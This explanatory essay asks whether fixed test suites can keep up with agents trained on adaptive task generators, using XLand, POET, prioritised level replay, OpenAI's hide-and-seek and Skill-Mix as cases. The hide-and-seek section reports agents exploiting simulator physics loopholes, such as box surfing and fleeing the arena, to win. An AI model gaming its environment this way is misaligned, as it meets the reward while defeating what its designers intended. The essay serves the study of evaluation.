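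### Nearby tasks may have similar scores

A suite can also represent untested tasks that are merely similar to the tested ones. The mathematical condition for this is smoothness. Let d(x, y) be the distance between tasks x and y, on some chosen scale, and let f(x) be an agent's score on x. The score is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of tasks. L limits how quickly the score can change as the task changes. If every untested task lies within distance r of a tested one, its score can differ from that test's score by at most L × r. The smallest number of tests that achieves this is the covering number of the space at radius r.

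The number of tests needed to cover a task space, called its covering number, depends on how many features affect the score, and it can be small even when the space is infinite. If tasks differ only in the width of a gap, measured from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced tests put every width within 0.05 of a test. With two independent features, the same spacing takes 100 tests. With five it takes 100,000, and with 37 it takes 10³⁷.

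XLand's test set makes most sense if only a few features of a task affect scores. It varies the games along four features (competitiveness, balance, number of options and number of predicates) and the worlds along roughly one, difficulty of navigation. With four levels for each of the five features, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the set's 1,678 world-game pairs could include every one. If scores depended smoothly on those five features and on little else, the suite would be about the right size.

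The smoothness that Stooke and colleagues prove is of another kind. Their theorems concern properties of the games themselves. One is exploration difficulty, the share of predicate states in which no player earns reward, where a predicate state is one assignment of true or false to all the predicates. The distance between two goals is the share of predicate states in which one goal pays and the other doesn't. If a designer changes one goal in 2% of the states, exploration difficulty can change by at most 0.02. (The paper gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 for whole games. Because it averages distance over the players, the constant for two players should be 2.)

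A similar theorem covers cooperativeness, the share of rewarding states that reward everyone. If exploration difficulty, the share of states that reward nobody, stays fixed at k, the constant is 1/(1 − k), so the guarantee is weakest for games where reward is hardest to find. When 99% of states reward nobody, the constant is 100, and changing 1% of the states can turn a fully cooperative game into a fully competitive one.

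None of these theorems involves an agent's score, and the distance they use is a poor guide to what a player has to do. Suppose a goal has three options of three predicates each, all different, and each predicate is true in half of the states. The goal is then met in 1 − (7/8)³, or 33%, of states. Its distance is 0.33 from a goal that can never be met, but 0.44 from a second goal of the same form with no predicates in common. By this measure, the goal is closer to an impossible goal, on which any player would score zero, than to another ordinary one.

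The evidence that worlds vary smoothly is empirical. Stooke and colleagues altered 9 by 9 worlds up to 30 times, about one tile at a time, and compared the change in tile heights with the change in the lengths of the paths between tiles. Small changes in height mostly went with limited changes in the paths, which they take as a sign of smoothness. But they also report that a few alterations can greatly change a world's character. Replacing a ramp with a flat tile changes the height there by only a tenth of the full range, but if it was the only ramp to the floor with the target object, the best achievable score could drop from nearly the maximum to zero.

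No theorem or measurement of this kind exists for co-players, only the statement that their policies can vary smoothly. A co-player that tags the agent on sight may act just like a harmless one until it sees the agent.

### Testing a few parameters at a time

Software testers have faced the same explosion of combinations for decades. Their main tool is the covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any small group of parameters appears at least once. A program with 20 on-off switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of settings, but eight tests can cover all four combinations for every pair of switches.

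Eight tests are enough to cover all four on-off combinations for every pair of the 20 switches. Each switch's settings across the tests form a column of eight digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each switch gets a different column that starts with 0 and has exactly four 1s among the other seven digits. There are 35 such columns, so any 20 of them will do. The first test has every switch off, which covers off-off. Any two columns each have four 1s in the same seven places, so they must share a 1, which covers on-on. Because the two columns differ but have the same number of 1s, each also has a 1 where the other has a 0, which covers on-off and off-on.

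Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but still far fewer than trying everything. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten switches. If each parameter has v values, covering every combination of values for any t parameters takes at least vᵗ tests. Raising t by one multiplies that minimum by v, while the number of tests needed grows only logarithmically as parameters are added.

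This helps only if failures depend on few parameters at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions it took to trigger real faults. For example, a fault that makes a microwave oven's controller fail only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes takes two conditions. The paper analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.

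In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible settings. Testing every combination of values for any four inputs would take roughly 20,000 tests. NIST now describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

The data are biased toward simple faults because a fault enters an error report only after somebody triggers it, and faults that need many conditions are the least likely to be triggered. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls in the study contained enough detail to count the conditions. The finding is good evidence about the failures people encounter, but it does less to rule out others.

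### Whether agents fail the way programs do

XLand's games don't suit covering arrays very well. Covering arrays are efficient because each test sets every parameter, so a test with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs at once. An XLand test game has at most six predicates, which make 15 pairs. All 1,678 games can include at most 25,170 pairs, barely more than the 22,366 that 212 predicates can form. They can include at most 33,560 of the 1.6 million triples, or about 2%. Recolouring helps more here than it did with whole games. If colour makes no difference to a trained agent, the triples could fall into as few as about 7,200 kinds, and the test set might include most of them.

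Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and they mention the Mars Pathfinder, where a complex series of events locked up critical processes. An agent's behaviour nearly always depends on sequences. In XLand, for example, an agent's own choices determine much of what it sees next. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) lists timing, "more complex interactions" and the grouping of continuous values into classes among the limits of the method. Such grouping is hard for distances and harder for a co-player's policy.

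The case closest to an agent in the 2004 paper is the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of certain flaws in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. The study didn't test beyond pairs, so the engine and interface bugs it missed may have needed three conditions or ten. People wrote the Remote Agent's rules, and a programmer's "if" statement usually mentions a handful of variables, which may be why most software faults depend on only a few conditions. Training a neural network puts no such limit on how many inputs can jointly affect an action. Kuhn and colleagues ask for studies of other classes of software, and their data include no learned agents.

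Tasks with many steps may be harder for a fixed suite to cover, depending on why the agent fails. An agent can fail a task with many requirements for a simple reason. Suppose a task requires four rules in order, and the agent fails because it can't carry a pyramid up a ramp. It would fail any task with a pyramid and a ramp, so testing that pair would reveal the problem.

The hard case for a test suite is an agent that can handle any few of the conditions but not all of them together. In one hand-written XLand 2.0 task, the player must hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, another destroys the ingredients, and the world has one-way drops and limited visibility. An agent might handle hidden rules in an open room, and one-way drops when the rules are visible, yet run out of memory or time when it faces all the conditions at once. A suite that covered only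 pairs of these conditions could miss that failure. If a failure needed nine on-off conditions at once, covering all such combinations would take at least 2⁹ = 512 tests, or at least a billion with ten values per condition.

The same distinction determines how fast a suite falls behind as designers add parts. Doubling XLand's predicates from 212 to 424 would multiply the number of two-player games by about 270,000, but the number of predicate triples by only eight and pairs by four. If agents' failures depend on two or three predicates at a time, testers could keep up by writing several times as many tests. They would have much more trouble if the new parts also made failures depend on more conditions at once. With ten values per parameter, going from four-way to six-way coverage raises the minimum number of tests from 10,000 to a million, even if the designers add no parameters.

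## Task generators that change as the agent learns

When designers add parts to a generator, they know what they added and can write tests for it. But many generators also change their output on their own as the agent improves. The people who wrote a fixed suite may then be testing an agent that spent most of its training on tasks they never looked at. How much this matters depends on whether the generator now produces tasks it couldn't have produced before or only produces some of the old ones more often.

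### Three kinds of generator

Let P₀ be the distribution from which testers draw a suite before training starts, and let Pₜ be the distribution of training tasks at time t.

Some generators sample tasks from a fixed distribution over a fixed space, so Pₜ equals P₀. Craftax, a survival game with nine floors of increasingly difficult enemies, is an example. It builds a new world for each episode regardless of the player's skill. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent at the time averaged 18% of the maximum reward. As agents improve they will reach deeper floors, but a suite of random Craftax worlds already contains those floors, so it doesn't go out of date.

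Other generators keep the space of tasks fixed but change the distribution over it. Every task they produce late in training was possible from the start, though perhaps very rare. XLand's worlds and games work this way. In a third group, the space itself grows, so late tasks may include some that had zero probability under P₀.

The generator's changes don't matter if testers only want to know the agent's average score on P₀, because the suite is still a random sample from P₀. That score may be all they need if P₀ describes the tasks that users will bring. But the coverage argument is about what the agent has learned from Pₜ.

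A small shift from P₀ to Pₜ has little effect on the agent's average score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and 30% of the probability moves to other tasks, the two averages can differ by at most 0.3. After a large shift, few of the suite's tests may be relevant. If training has narrowed to tasks that make up 1% of P₀, only about 100 of 10,000 tests fall in that region, and the margin of error for the average there is 0.14, compared with 0.014 for the full suite. If the region makes up one millionth of P₀, the suite will probably contain no test from it. And if Pₜ has moved to tasks with zero probability under P₀, even a larger sample from P₀ won't include them.

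### How XLand picks its training tasks

Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. Stooke and colleagues therefore put a filter between the generator and the agent. The generator proposes a task in much the same way as it proposes tasks for evaluation. The agent then plays ten episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three checks:

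- The agent seldom gets a high score, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent usually beats random play by some margin, so the task is within its reach.
- Random play scores badly, so the agent has to do something sensible to earn reward.

One possible setting would reject any task where random play averages at least 5 points out of 900, or where the agent scores above 450 in any of the ten episodes.

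The thresholds change too. A population of agents trains in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the training program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. After some days, a new generation begins. Its agents start by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joins the pool of co-players. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations.

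In a test of the method's components, switching off this filter cut performance on the harder tasks by about 65%. With the filter on, the training tasks changed substantially, though nobody had specified the direction. From the third generation onward, the agents faced stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, and they had to change more things in the world before earning any reward.

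For worlds and games, however, the filter can only discard proposals. If it accepts one proposal in 100, no task can become more than 100 times as common in training as it was among the proposals. A kind of task that makes up 10% of training must then make up at least 0.1% of the proposals, so 10,000 random tests should include ten or more examples of it. XLand's suite does better than a random one here because it is balanced by competitiveness and number of options, two of the features that drifted during training.

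Each generation adds a new agent as a co-player, but the test set keeps its original seven co-players, so by the fifth generation the agent is training against opponents that the test set doesn't contain.

### Why XLand's score changes with each generation

Raw scores on different XLand tasks aren't comparable, and nobody knows the best possible score for most tasks. Stooke and colleagues therefore compare an agent with the best play seen so far. For each goal, they average the agent's score over many worlds against the hardest mix of known co-players, then divide it by the score of the best mix of known agents in the same position.

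The divisor has to rise as agents improve. Suppose the best known agents score 300 on some goal and a new agent scores 240, for a normalized score of 0.8. If the next generation reaches 480, the same 240 points give a score of 0.5. If the team had kept the old divisor, it would have treated 300 as nearly perfect long after agents could do better.

The normalised percentiles are the 0th to 50th percentiles of the agent's score divided by the reference score on each goal. These 51 numbers show failures that an average could hide. A 10th percentile of 0.82 means the agent gets at least 82% of the reference score on about nine-tenths of the goals. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on all 51 numbers and strictly better on at least one. The percentiles stop at the median so that an agent can't make up for failing on half the goals by excelling at the rest.

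Stooke and colleagues apply the moving version of this score only to a validation set, which steers training. It has 2,900 world-game pairs, and its pool of co-players gains a member with each generation. For the results that they publish, they use the fixed test set:

| On the fixed test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
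| Median | 79% | 112% |

The median of 112% means that on half of the goals the final agent beat the reference score by 12% or more. The fixed test could still measure that improvement because agents could score higher than the reference, but it measured it only against old opponents. The choice of opponent can affect how an agent behaves. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later versions of the agent tended to cooperate with copies of themselves and to dominate versions from early in training.

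### Prioritised level replay

A filter like XLand's accepts or rejects each task. Prioritised level replay also ranks tasks and returns to the most useful ones. A level here is one configuration of an environment, such as one maze.

Ideally the method would rank levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Since the best score is usually unknown, it needs a substitute. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) uses the agent's own prediction errors. At every step the agent estimates how much reward is still to come, V(s). After the next step it can compare that estimate with what happened:

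δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount on later reward. If the agent expected 10 more points, received 1 and now expects another 4, then δ is −5 (with γ = 1). The method smooths these errors, then scores a level by the size of the smoothed values, ignoring their sign so that positive and negative values don't cancel out.

Training then alternates between two steps. With some probability, the generator makes a new level and the agent plays it. If the level scores high enough, it enters a store of fixed size and pushes out a worse one. Otherwise the agent trains on a level from the store. In the version that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes, the chance of picking a level combines its rank in the store with the time since its last use. If τ is the weight on waiting time, the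 chance is

(1 − τ) × (share by rank) + τ × (share by waiting time)

where the share by rank is proportional to 1/rank. Take a store of three levels with τ = 0.2. Ranks 1, 2 and 3 give shares of 55%, 27% and 18%. If the levels last came up 1, 4 and 15 turns ago, the shares by waiting time are 5%, 20% and 75%. The combined chances are about 45%, 26% and 29%, so the lowest-ranked level comes up more often than the middle one because it has waited longer.

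AdA, the DeepMind agent trained in XLand 2.0, learned from a store of this kind. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the program keeps drawing candidates from a large pool of tasks sampled in advance. Each candidate replaces the lowest-scoring task in the store if its estimated regret is higher. The task space never changes, and the 1,000 test tasks come from the same distribution as the pool, so P₀ describes both the pool and the test tasks.

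A store of selected tasks can concentrate training much more than a filter with a fixed acceptance rate. For example, if a store held the best 1,000 of ten million candidates, the agent would be training on a ten-thousandth of the pool, and a suite of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the pool would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of the stored tasks. The suite would still measure average performance on the pool as accurately as before, but it would provide very little information about the tasks the agent has been practising.

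It is less clear whether the agent learns anything new on those tasks, because prediction error is an imperfect proxy for regret. If a level's reward depends on a coin toss, the agent keeps making prediction errors even after it has learned everything it can. *Prioritized Level Replay* warns that training can also collapse onto a limited set of levels unless a level's score falls as the agent revisits it.

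The same method can select co-players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which gives each co-player its own store of levels and trains the agent on pairs of level and co-player with high regret. Choosing the two jointly matters because the level and co-player that are each hardest on average may not make the hardest pair. During training, laser-tag arenas gained more walls and racing tracks gained sharper turns. Samvelyan tested the agents on a fixed set of human-designed arenas and on Formula 1 tracks. Those tests don't depend on the generator's early output, so its drift toward harder tracks is no reason to think they went out of date.

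### POET's growing collection of obstacle courses

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) starts from a single easy task and builds new ones by altering those it has. The tasks are two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated walker with two legs. Each course has its own agent. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Enhanced POET*, the program repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well. It drops any new course that is too easy or too hard for the current agents and keeps those that differ most from earlier courses.
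2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The transfers matter because a gait that evolved for one obstacle sometimes turns out to be the right starting point for another.

Original POET describes a course by a few numbers that set the roughness of the ground and the ranges of stump heights and gap widths. Enhanced POET replaces these with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks are so simple that they produce only flat or sloping ground. As random changes add nodes and connections, the landscapes become more intricate. In principle, such networks can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

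Because of this change, the program could no longer compare two courses by their stumps and gaps, so Wang and colleagues compare them by how the agents rank on each. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps to step over. If the agents rank in a new order on a course, that course probably poses a new kind of problem, whatever it looks like.

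The accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS) is used to measure whether the system is still inventing new courses. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent from the run so far, and if some agent later solved it. A course that an old agent could already handle therefore doesn't count.

Over five runs of each system, original POET's count at first kept pace with Enhanced POET's but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, when the system was running out of new courses to make. Enhanced POET's count was still rising almost linearly at 60,000 iterations. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra training that harder courses need.

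POET's late courses were harder than its early ones. Wang and colleagues picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and gave two standard learning algorithms as much computation as POET had used on each. The algorithms could solve early courses but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Starting them on flat ground and raising the terrain in steps of 2% didn't help much.

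A test suite drawn from Enhanced POET's first courses would have contained flat and sloping ground, and testers would have learned almost nothing about later walkers from a perfect score. ANNECS is better evidence that agents gained abilities than a plain count of tasks, because no earlier agent had mastered the courses it counts at the start. But a slightly rougher course might raise the count, so 100 new courses could represent far fewer than 100 new abilities.

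### When a fixed encoding keeps a suite current

An encoding is the set of numbers or symbols from which a generator builds a task. Opponents of the coverage argument can reply that if the encoding is fixed, the agent's progress may change which tasks the curriculum presents, but it can't add to the tasks the encoding allows. On this view, testers who spread their suite over the whole encoding, rather than copying the tasks generated at the start of training, have already covered wherever training might go.

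For original POET this reply is convincing. If each range takes two numbers, a course has five numbers. Five levels of each number give at most 3,125 combinations, and the suite needs no stumps higher than the walker could ever clear. As long as performance changes gradually between neighbouring combinations, a suite written on the first day would still be good after 60,000 iterations, and would include courses that the generator hadn't reached yet. Original POET also stopped finding new tasks, which supports the reply because testers would then have no new tasks to add to the suite.

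The reply is weaker when the encoding is fixed but has many independent parts. XLand's goal language doesn't change, but a few thousand tests can't densely cover 10³⁷ games, so testers have to choose which features to vary. Their choice worked for competitiveness and number of options. But if training had concentrated on a feature they hadn't thought to vary, the suite could have had almost no tests where the agent was learning most. The reply therefore holds only if a few features of the encoding affect performance and testers know which ones.

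Enhanced POET can generate far more landscapes than a tester with a limited budget could cover. Even with only ten possible heights at each of 40 points along the ground, there are 10⁴⁰ landscapes, and the networks that generate them can produce much finer detail. One could say that the space of landscapes never grew, because it contained every possible landscape from the beginning and the networks merely took time to reach the complicated ones. That is formally true, but it makes little difference to the tester, who could not have covered the space at any stage.

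The reply may eventually hold even here, because of physical limits. Wang and colleagues expect that Enhanced POET will one day run out of courses that its walker can physically cross. A suite spread over everything the walker can cross would then be complete, but someone would have to know those limits before training reached them.

### Hide-and-seek: the worlds stay the same and the opponents change

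The fixed-encoding reply doesn't cover co-players, whose behaviour doesn't come from the encoding of worlds. The world generator in OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study didn't change during training, so the study shows how much difference co-players can make.

Baker and colleagues placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it so that only their own team could unlock it. An episode lasted 240 timesteps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40%. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per timestep if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers got the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far, so agents got no direct reward for touching boxes or ramps.

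The autocurriculum between the two teams produced six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | Total episodes, roughly |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
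| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after agents learned to lock the ramps, but agents then learned to ride on top of boxes, which the researchers call box surfing. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is standing on the ground, so an agent that grabs the box under its feet and moves takes the box with it. OpenAI wrote that some of the strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported".

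Agents found other loopholes. Some hiders ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and others exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes.

The physics that allowed box surfing was there from the first episode. A suite written on the first day could have included every sensible arrangement of walls, boxes and ramps, and it would have remained a good sample of arrangements. But without a seeker that could surf, it couldn't have tested whether a hider's shelter was safe from surfing seekers. The seekers' behavior comes from a neural network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers, and no one knows how to spread tests over everything such a network might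 learn to do. Testers can add stronger co-players to a suite only after someone has trained them.

The hiders' reward also wouldn't have shown that they had learned to defend against surfing. It kept falling afterward, probably because teams of one or two didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

The series did end, though. Baker and colleagues call the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that the agents would go beyond six stages without changes to the environment. When they made the worlds less varied by removing the walls, only four stages appeared, and when they also reduced each team to one agent, only two did. An autocurriculum may therefore depend on how rich its environment is, and in a simple enough environment, even opponents that learn may soon stop producing new strategies.

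#### A fixed suite for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues proposed a fixed suite of five tests. They trained each agent further on the test itself and compared it with two others, one that started from scratch and one that had first trained alone with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Agent from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the explorer |
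| Lock and return | Lock a box and go back to where it started | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Find out in which order four boxes will lock | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, but slower |

The shelter result is the strangest, since these agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in a game where they learned to build shelters. According to OpenAI, the agents' behaviour in the game showed that they could place objects precisely, but they needed a lot more training to use that skill elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are "entangled", meaning the network hasn't stored them in a form it can easily reuse.

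They then ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. Memory seemed to improve steadily, with agents from the last stage doing 20% better on lock and return than agents from the first. Agents from the first stage were very good at counting objects, much better than any of the alternatives, but later agents lost the ability. On the two construction tests, agents from the first stage did about as well as the rest, even though they hadn't yet learned to use tools.

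A suite that included construction tests failed to show that agents had learned to construct things. This doesn't fit the coverage argument neatly, because the suite did test the relevant skill. But success in the game didn't predict success on the tests, which is a problem for anyone who wants a few tests to stand in for many tasks. The tests also measured how quickly agents learned with extra training, so they could have missed things the agents already did well in their own environment. The results come from three training runs for most tests and six for construction from blueprint, and the differences are small.

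The loss of object counting complicates the claim that untested abilities multiply. An agent may lose old abilities as it gains new ones, so the total could stay level. A fixed suite helps detect such losses, since the generator may have stopped producing the tasks that would reveal them.

### Environments that models write

Designers can build a generator with fewer built-in limits by having another AI model design the tasks. OMNI-EPIC (2024) uses language models to write the code for new environments and their rewards, and to judge whether a proposed task is interestingly different from earlier ones. Code can describe almost any rule, so its designers don't need to list the possible obstacles or relations in advance, as the designers of POET and XLand did. Another approach is to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, and let the agent practise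 in the predicted environment.

More recent work combines model-generated environments with the older methods for choosing among them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses prioritised level replay to decide which stored levels the agent should practise. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also switches between newly generated levels and a store of old ones, and it randomly varies the length of the new episodes. However large the space of possible environments, the agent's replayed levels come from a limited store at any moment, so the number of programs a language model could write is a poor measure of how fast the agent's training is diversifying. A better measure would be how quickly the store's contents change, and whether the new levels require anything that the ones they replaced did not.

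The fixed-encoding reply is weakest for a generator of this kind. The encoding is fixed in the sense that every environment a language model could write is a program, and the rules of the programming language don't change during training. But testers can't cover all programs with a grid, as they could with stump heights and gap widths, because they have no short list of features along which programs vary. They could sample the model's output on the first day, but if the model writes later tasks in response to what the agent has learned, they can learn little from that sample about the tasks it will write in a month.

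These generators may produce much less varied tasks than the programming language allows. A language model may keep returning to familiar kinds of task, and a world model is unlikely to be reliable far from its training data. If so, a suite that covers those familiar kinds could remain useful for a long time. Testers could check this by comparing environments from early and late in a run, as Wang and colleagues did for obstacle courses, and seeing whether agents that do well on the early ones fail on the late ones.

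## Whether new tasks bring new competencies

The argument against fixed suites assumes that new tasks keep demanding new competencies. How often they do depends partly on how testers count competencies.

### When to count two competencies instead of one

Testers could treat two competencies as distinct for any of these reasons:

- Some agent has one without the other.
- Agents learn them at different times.
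- An agent that has both can fail at one while still succeeding at the other.

In an XLand-style holding game, the goal is hold(me, purple sphere). In a stealth game, the agent must also stay out of its opponent's sight, so the goal is hold(me, purple sphere) and not(see(opponent, me)). An agent that always walks straight to the sphere does well in the holding game and badly in the stealth game, so it has one competency without the other.

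But that agent may be unable to hide at all. To show that holding while hiding is a separate competency, testers need an agent that can do each alone but not both at once. Such an agent might fetch spheres by crossing open ground and hide by running away, but never have learned to carry a sphere along a longer path behind a wall. Testers also need to check that the stealth game is possible in the world they chose, because an extra condition can only lower the best achievable score, and every agent will fail if there is nothing to hide behind.

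Suppose a suite has one test of holding and one of hiding. A coarse count recognizes two competencies, and the suite covers both. A fine count adds holding while hiding, and the suite covers two out of three. Now let the generator add abilities, and let the testers keep up by writing one test for each:

| Basic abilities, each with its own test | Coverage, coarse count | Coverage, counting pairs as well |
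|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 18% |
| 50 | 100% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% |

With s abilities, the fine count gives a coverage of 2/(s + 1). Both columns describe the same agent and the same suite, yet the suite covers almost nothing on the fine count when s is large and never falls behind on the other count. Only evidence about how agents learn and fail can show which count is better.

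### What XLand's agents suggest about counting

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of their final agent during training and had every version play hide and seek against every other, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. They then calculated a mix of versions for each side such that neither could gain by switching. Early on, the newest versions were always the best hiders, but the oldest was still the best seeker. Later the seekers kept improving while the hiders stood still, and the lead changed several times. This timing is some evidence that hiding and seeking are distinct competencies, if competencies learned at different times count as distinct.

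Tasks learned at different times may also draw on the same ability. A child usually learns to add three-digit numbers after two-digit ones, but few people would call these separate abilities. In XLand's Capture the Flag, the fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often couldn't find its way home. In King of the Hill, it could push its rival off the summit but sometimes got stuck on the way up. The fifth-generation agent did better at both games, and Stooke and colleagues describe better navigation in each. A tester who counted games would have recorded two gains, though there may have been only one.

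Separate failures are hard to interpret too. The final agent built a ramp in one hand-written task but failed whenever it needed several to climb multiple floors. Perhaps building a series of ramps takes planning that building one doesn't. Or perhaps the agent only occasionally gets a ramp into place. If it succeeded one time in three, it would manage three ramps in a row only one time in 27, so testers could mistake an unreliable skill for a missing one.

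So a failure on a combination is evidence of a new competency only if the agent does worse than its success on the parts would predict. Testing this requires success rates for both the parts and the combination, and the XLand results don't include them for ramp-building.

### A hundred skills make 75 million combinations

The argument for counting competencies finely is strongest when tasks require several skills at once. With 100 basic skills, there are 75,287,520 possible sets of five. Adding one more skill creates another 3,921,225.

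Suppose testers draw 10,000 of these sets at random and write a task for each. Every task also exercises the ten pairs, ten triples and five sets of four within its five skills.

| Skills in the combination | Possible combinations | Share in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 100% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 46% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.013% |

The suite includes each pair of skills about 20 times on average but almost none of the sets of five. It is excellent if agents fail only because they lack a single skill or can't combine two, but very poor if each set of five requires a competency of its own.

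### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical theory of how competence on combinations of skills grows, though it concerns language models and not agents in simulated worlds. They model language as a large collection of short texts, each of which requires a random set of k skills to understand, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that need that skill. Its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that need both, and so on for larger sets.

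They don't model training. Instead they start from an observed regularity, that a tenfold increase in a model's size and training data roughly halves its excess loss, meaning the prediction error beyond what the unpredictability of language makes unavoidable. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. A model ten times larger makes mistakes on about 5%.
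2. Join the texts into random pairs. A joined text contains a mistake if either half does, so the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of them.
3. Each joined text needs 2k skills, which one can regard as k random pairs of skills.
4. The larger model is therefore in the same position with pairs of skills as the smaller model was with single skills. Whatever the mathematics guarantees about the smaller model's single skills, it also guarantees about the larger model's pairs.

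Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for sets of four. With tens of thousands of skills, a corpus can't contain most sets of four, so a model that is competent on even a tenth of those sets must have learned combinations that weren't in the corpus.

Both sides of the dispute over fixed suites can use this result. A model gains competence on ever larger combinations of skills without anybody adding a new kind of task, so a suite that tests skills one at a time would miss much of what it gains. However, the guarantee for every size of combination improves as the loss falls, and developers already measure loss, so the gains don't each come as a separate surprise.

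The guarantee covers most combinations of skills, but not all. For example, it might be that the model understands at least 84% of the texts for at least 80% of combinations. With 75 million sets of five skills, the guarantee would then leave out 15 million. The theory also assumes that texts combine skills at random, that the questions closely track the excess loss, and that the test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. Arora and Goyal never say what combining two skills consists of. Instead, they count a mistake on a text against every skill the text needs.

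*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) handles the same issue by definition. In its model, skills are points in a graph, and a language model succeeds at a task that combines several skills if a path connects every pair of them. This definition is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence that real models can combine any skills they have.

### Skill-Mix and the fall from two skills to six

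*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. The researchers listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question, they picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences that showed all k skills. One prompt asked for two sentences about sewing that illustrated a metaphor, a red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). The test is also hard for people, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

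GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, attempted each of 100 combinations three times, and they kept its best score. Results for models from 2023 are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how performance on individual skills can relate to performance on combinations. If GPT-4 had the same fixed chance of showing each skill, independent of the others, its chance of showing all k skills would be that chance raised to the power k. The third column gives this prediction.

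| Skills requested | Average share of skills shown | Predicted chance of showing all | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The comparison is rough because an answer that strays off topic, makes no sense or runs too long gets no credit for skills in the average. Still, most of the fall from 97% to 29% looks like small chances of error adding up, and a tester who saw only the last column could easily overinterpret it.

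Testing skills in pairs, however, would have badly overestimated how often GPT-4 could combine five. It showed 96% of skills when asked for two at a time, which predicts an 82% chance of showing all five when asked for five. It actually showed all five 38% of the time, because each skill became less reliable when more were requested together.

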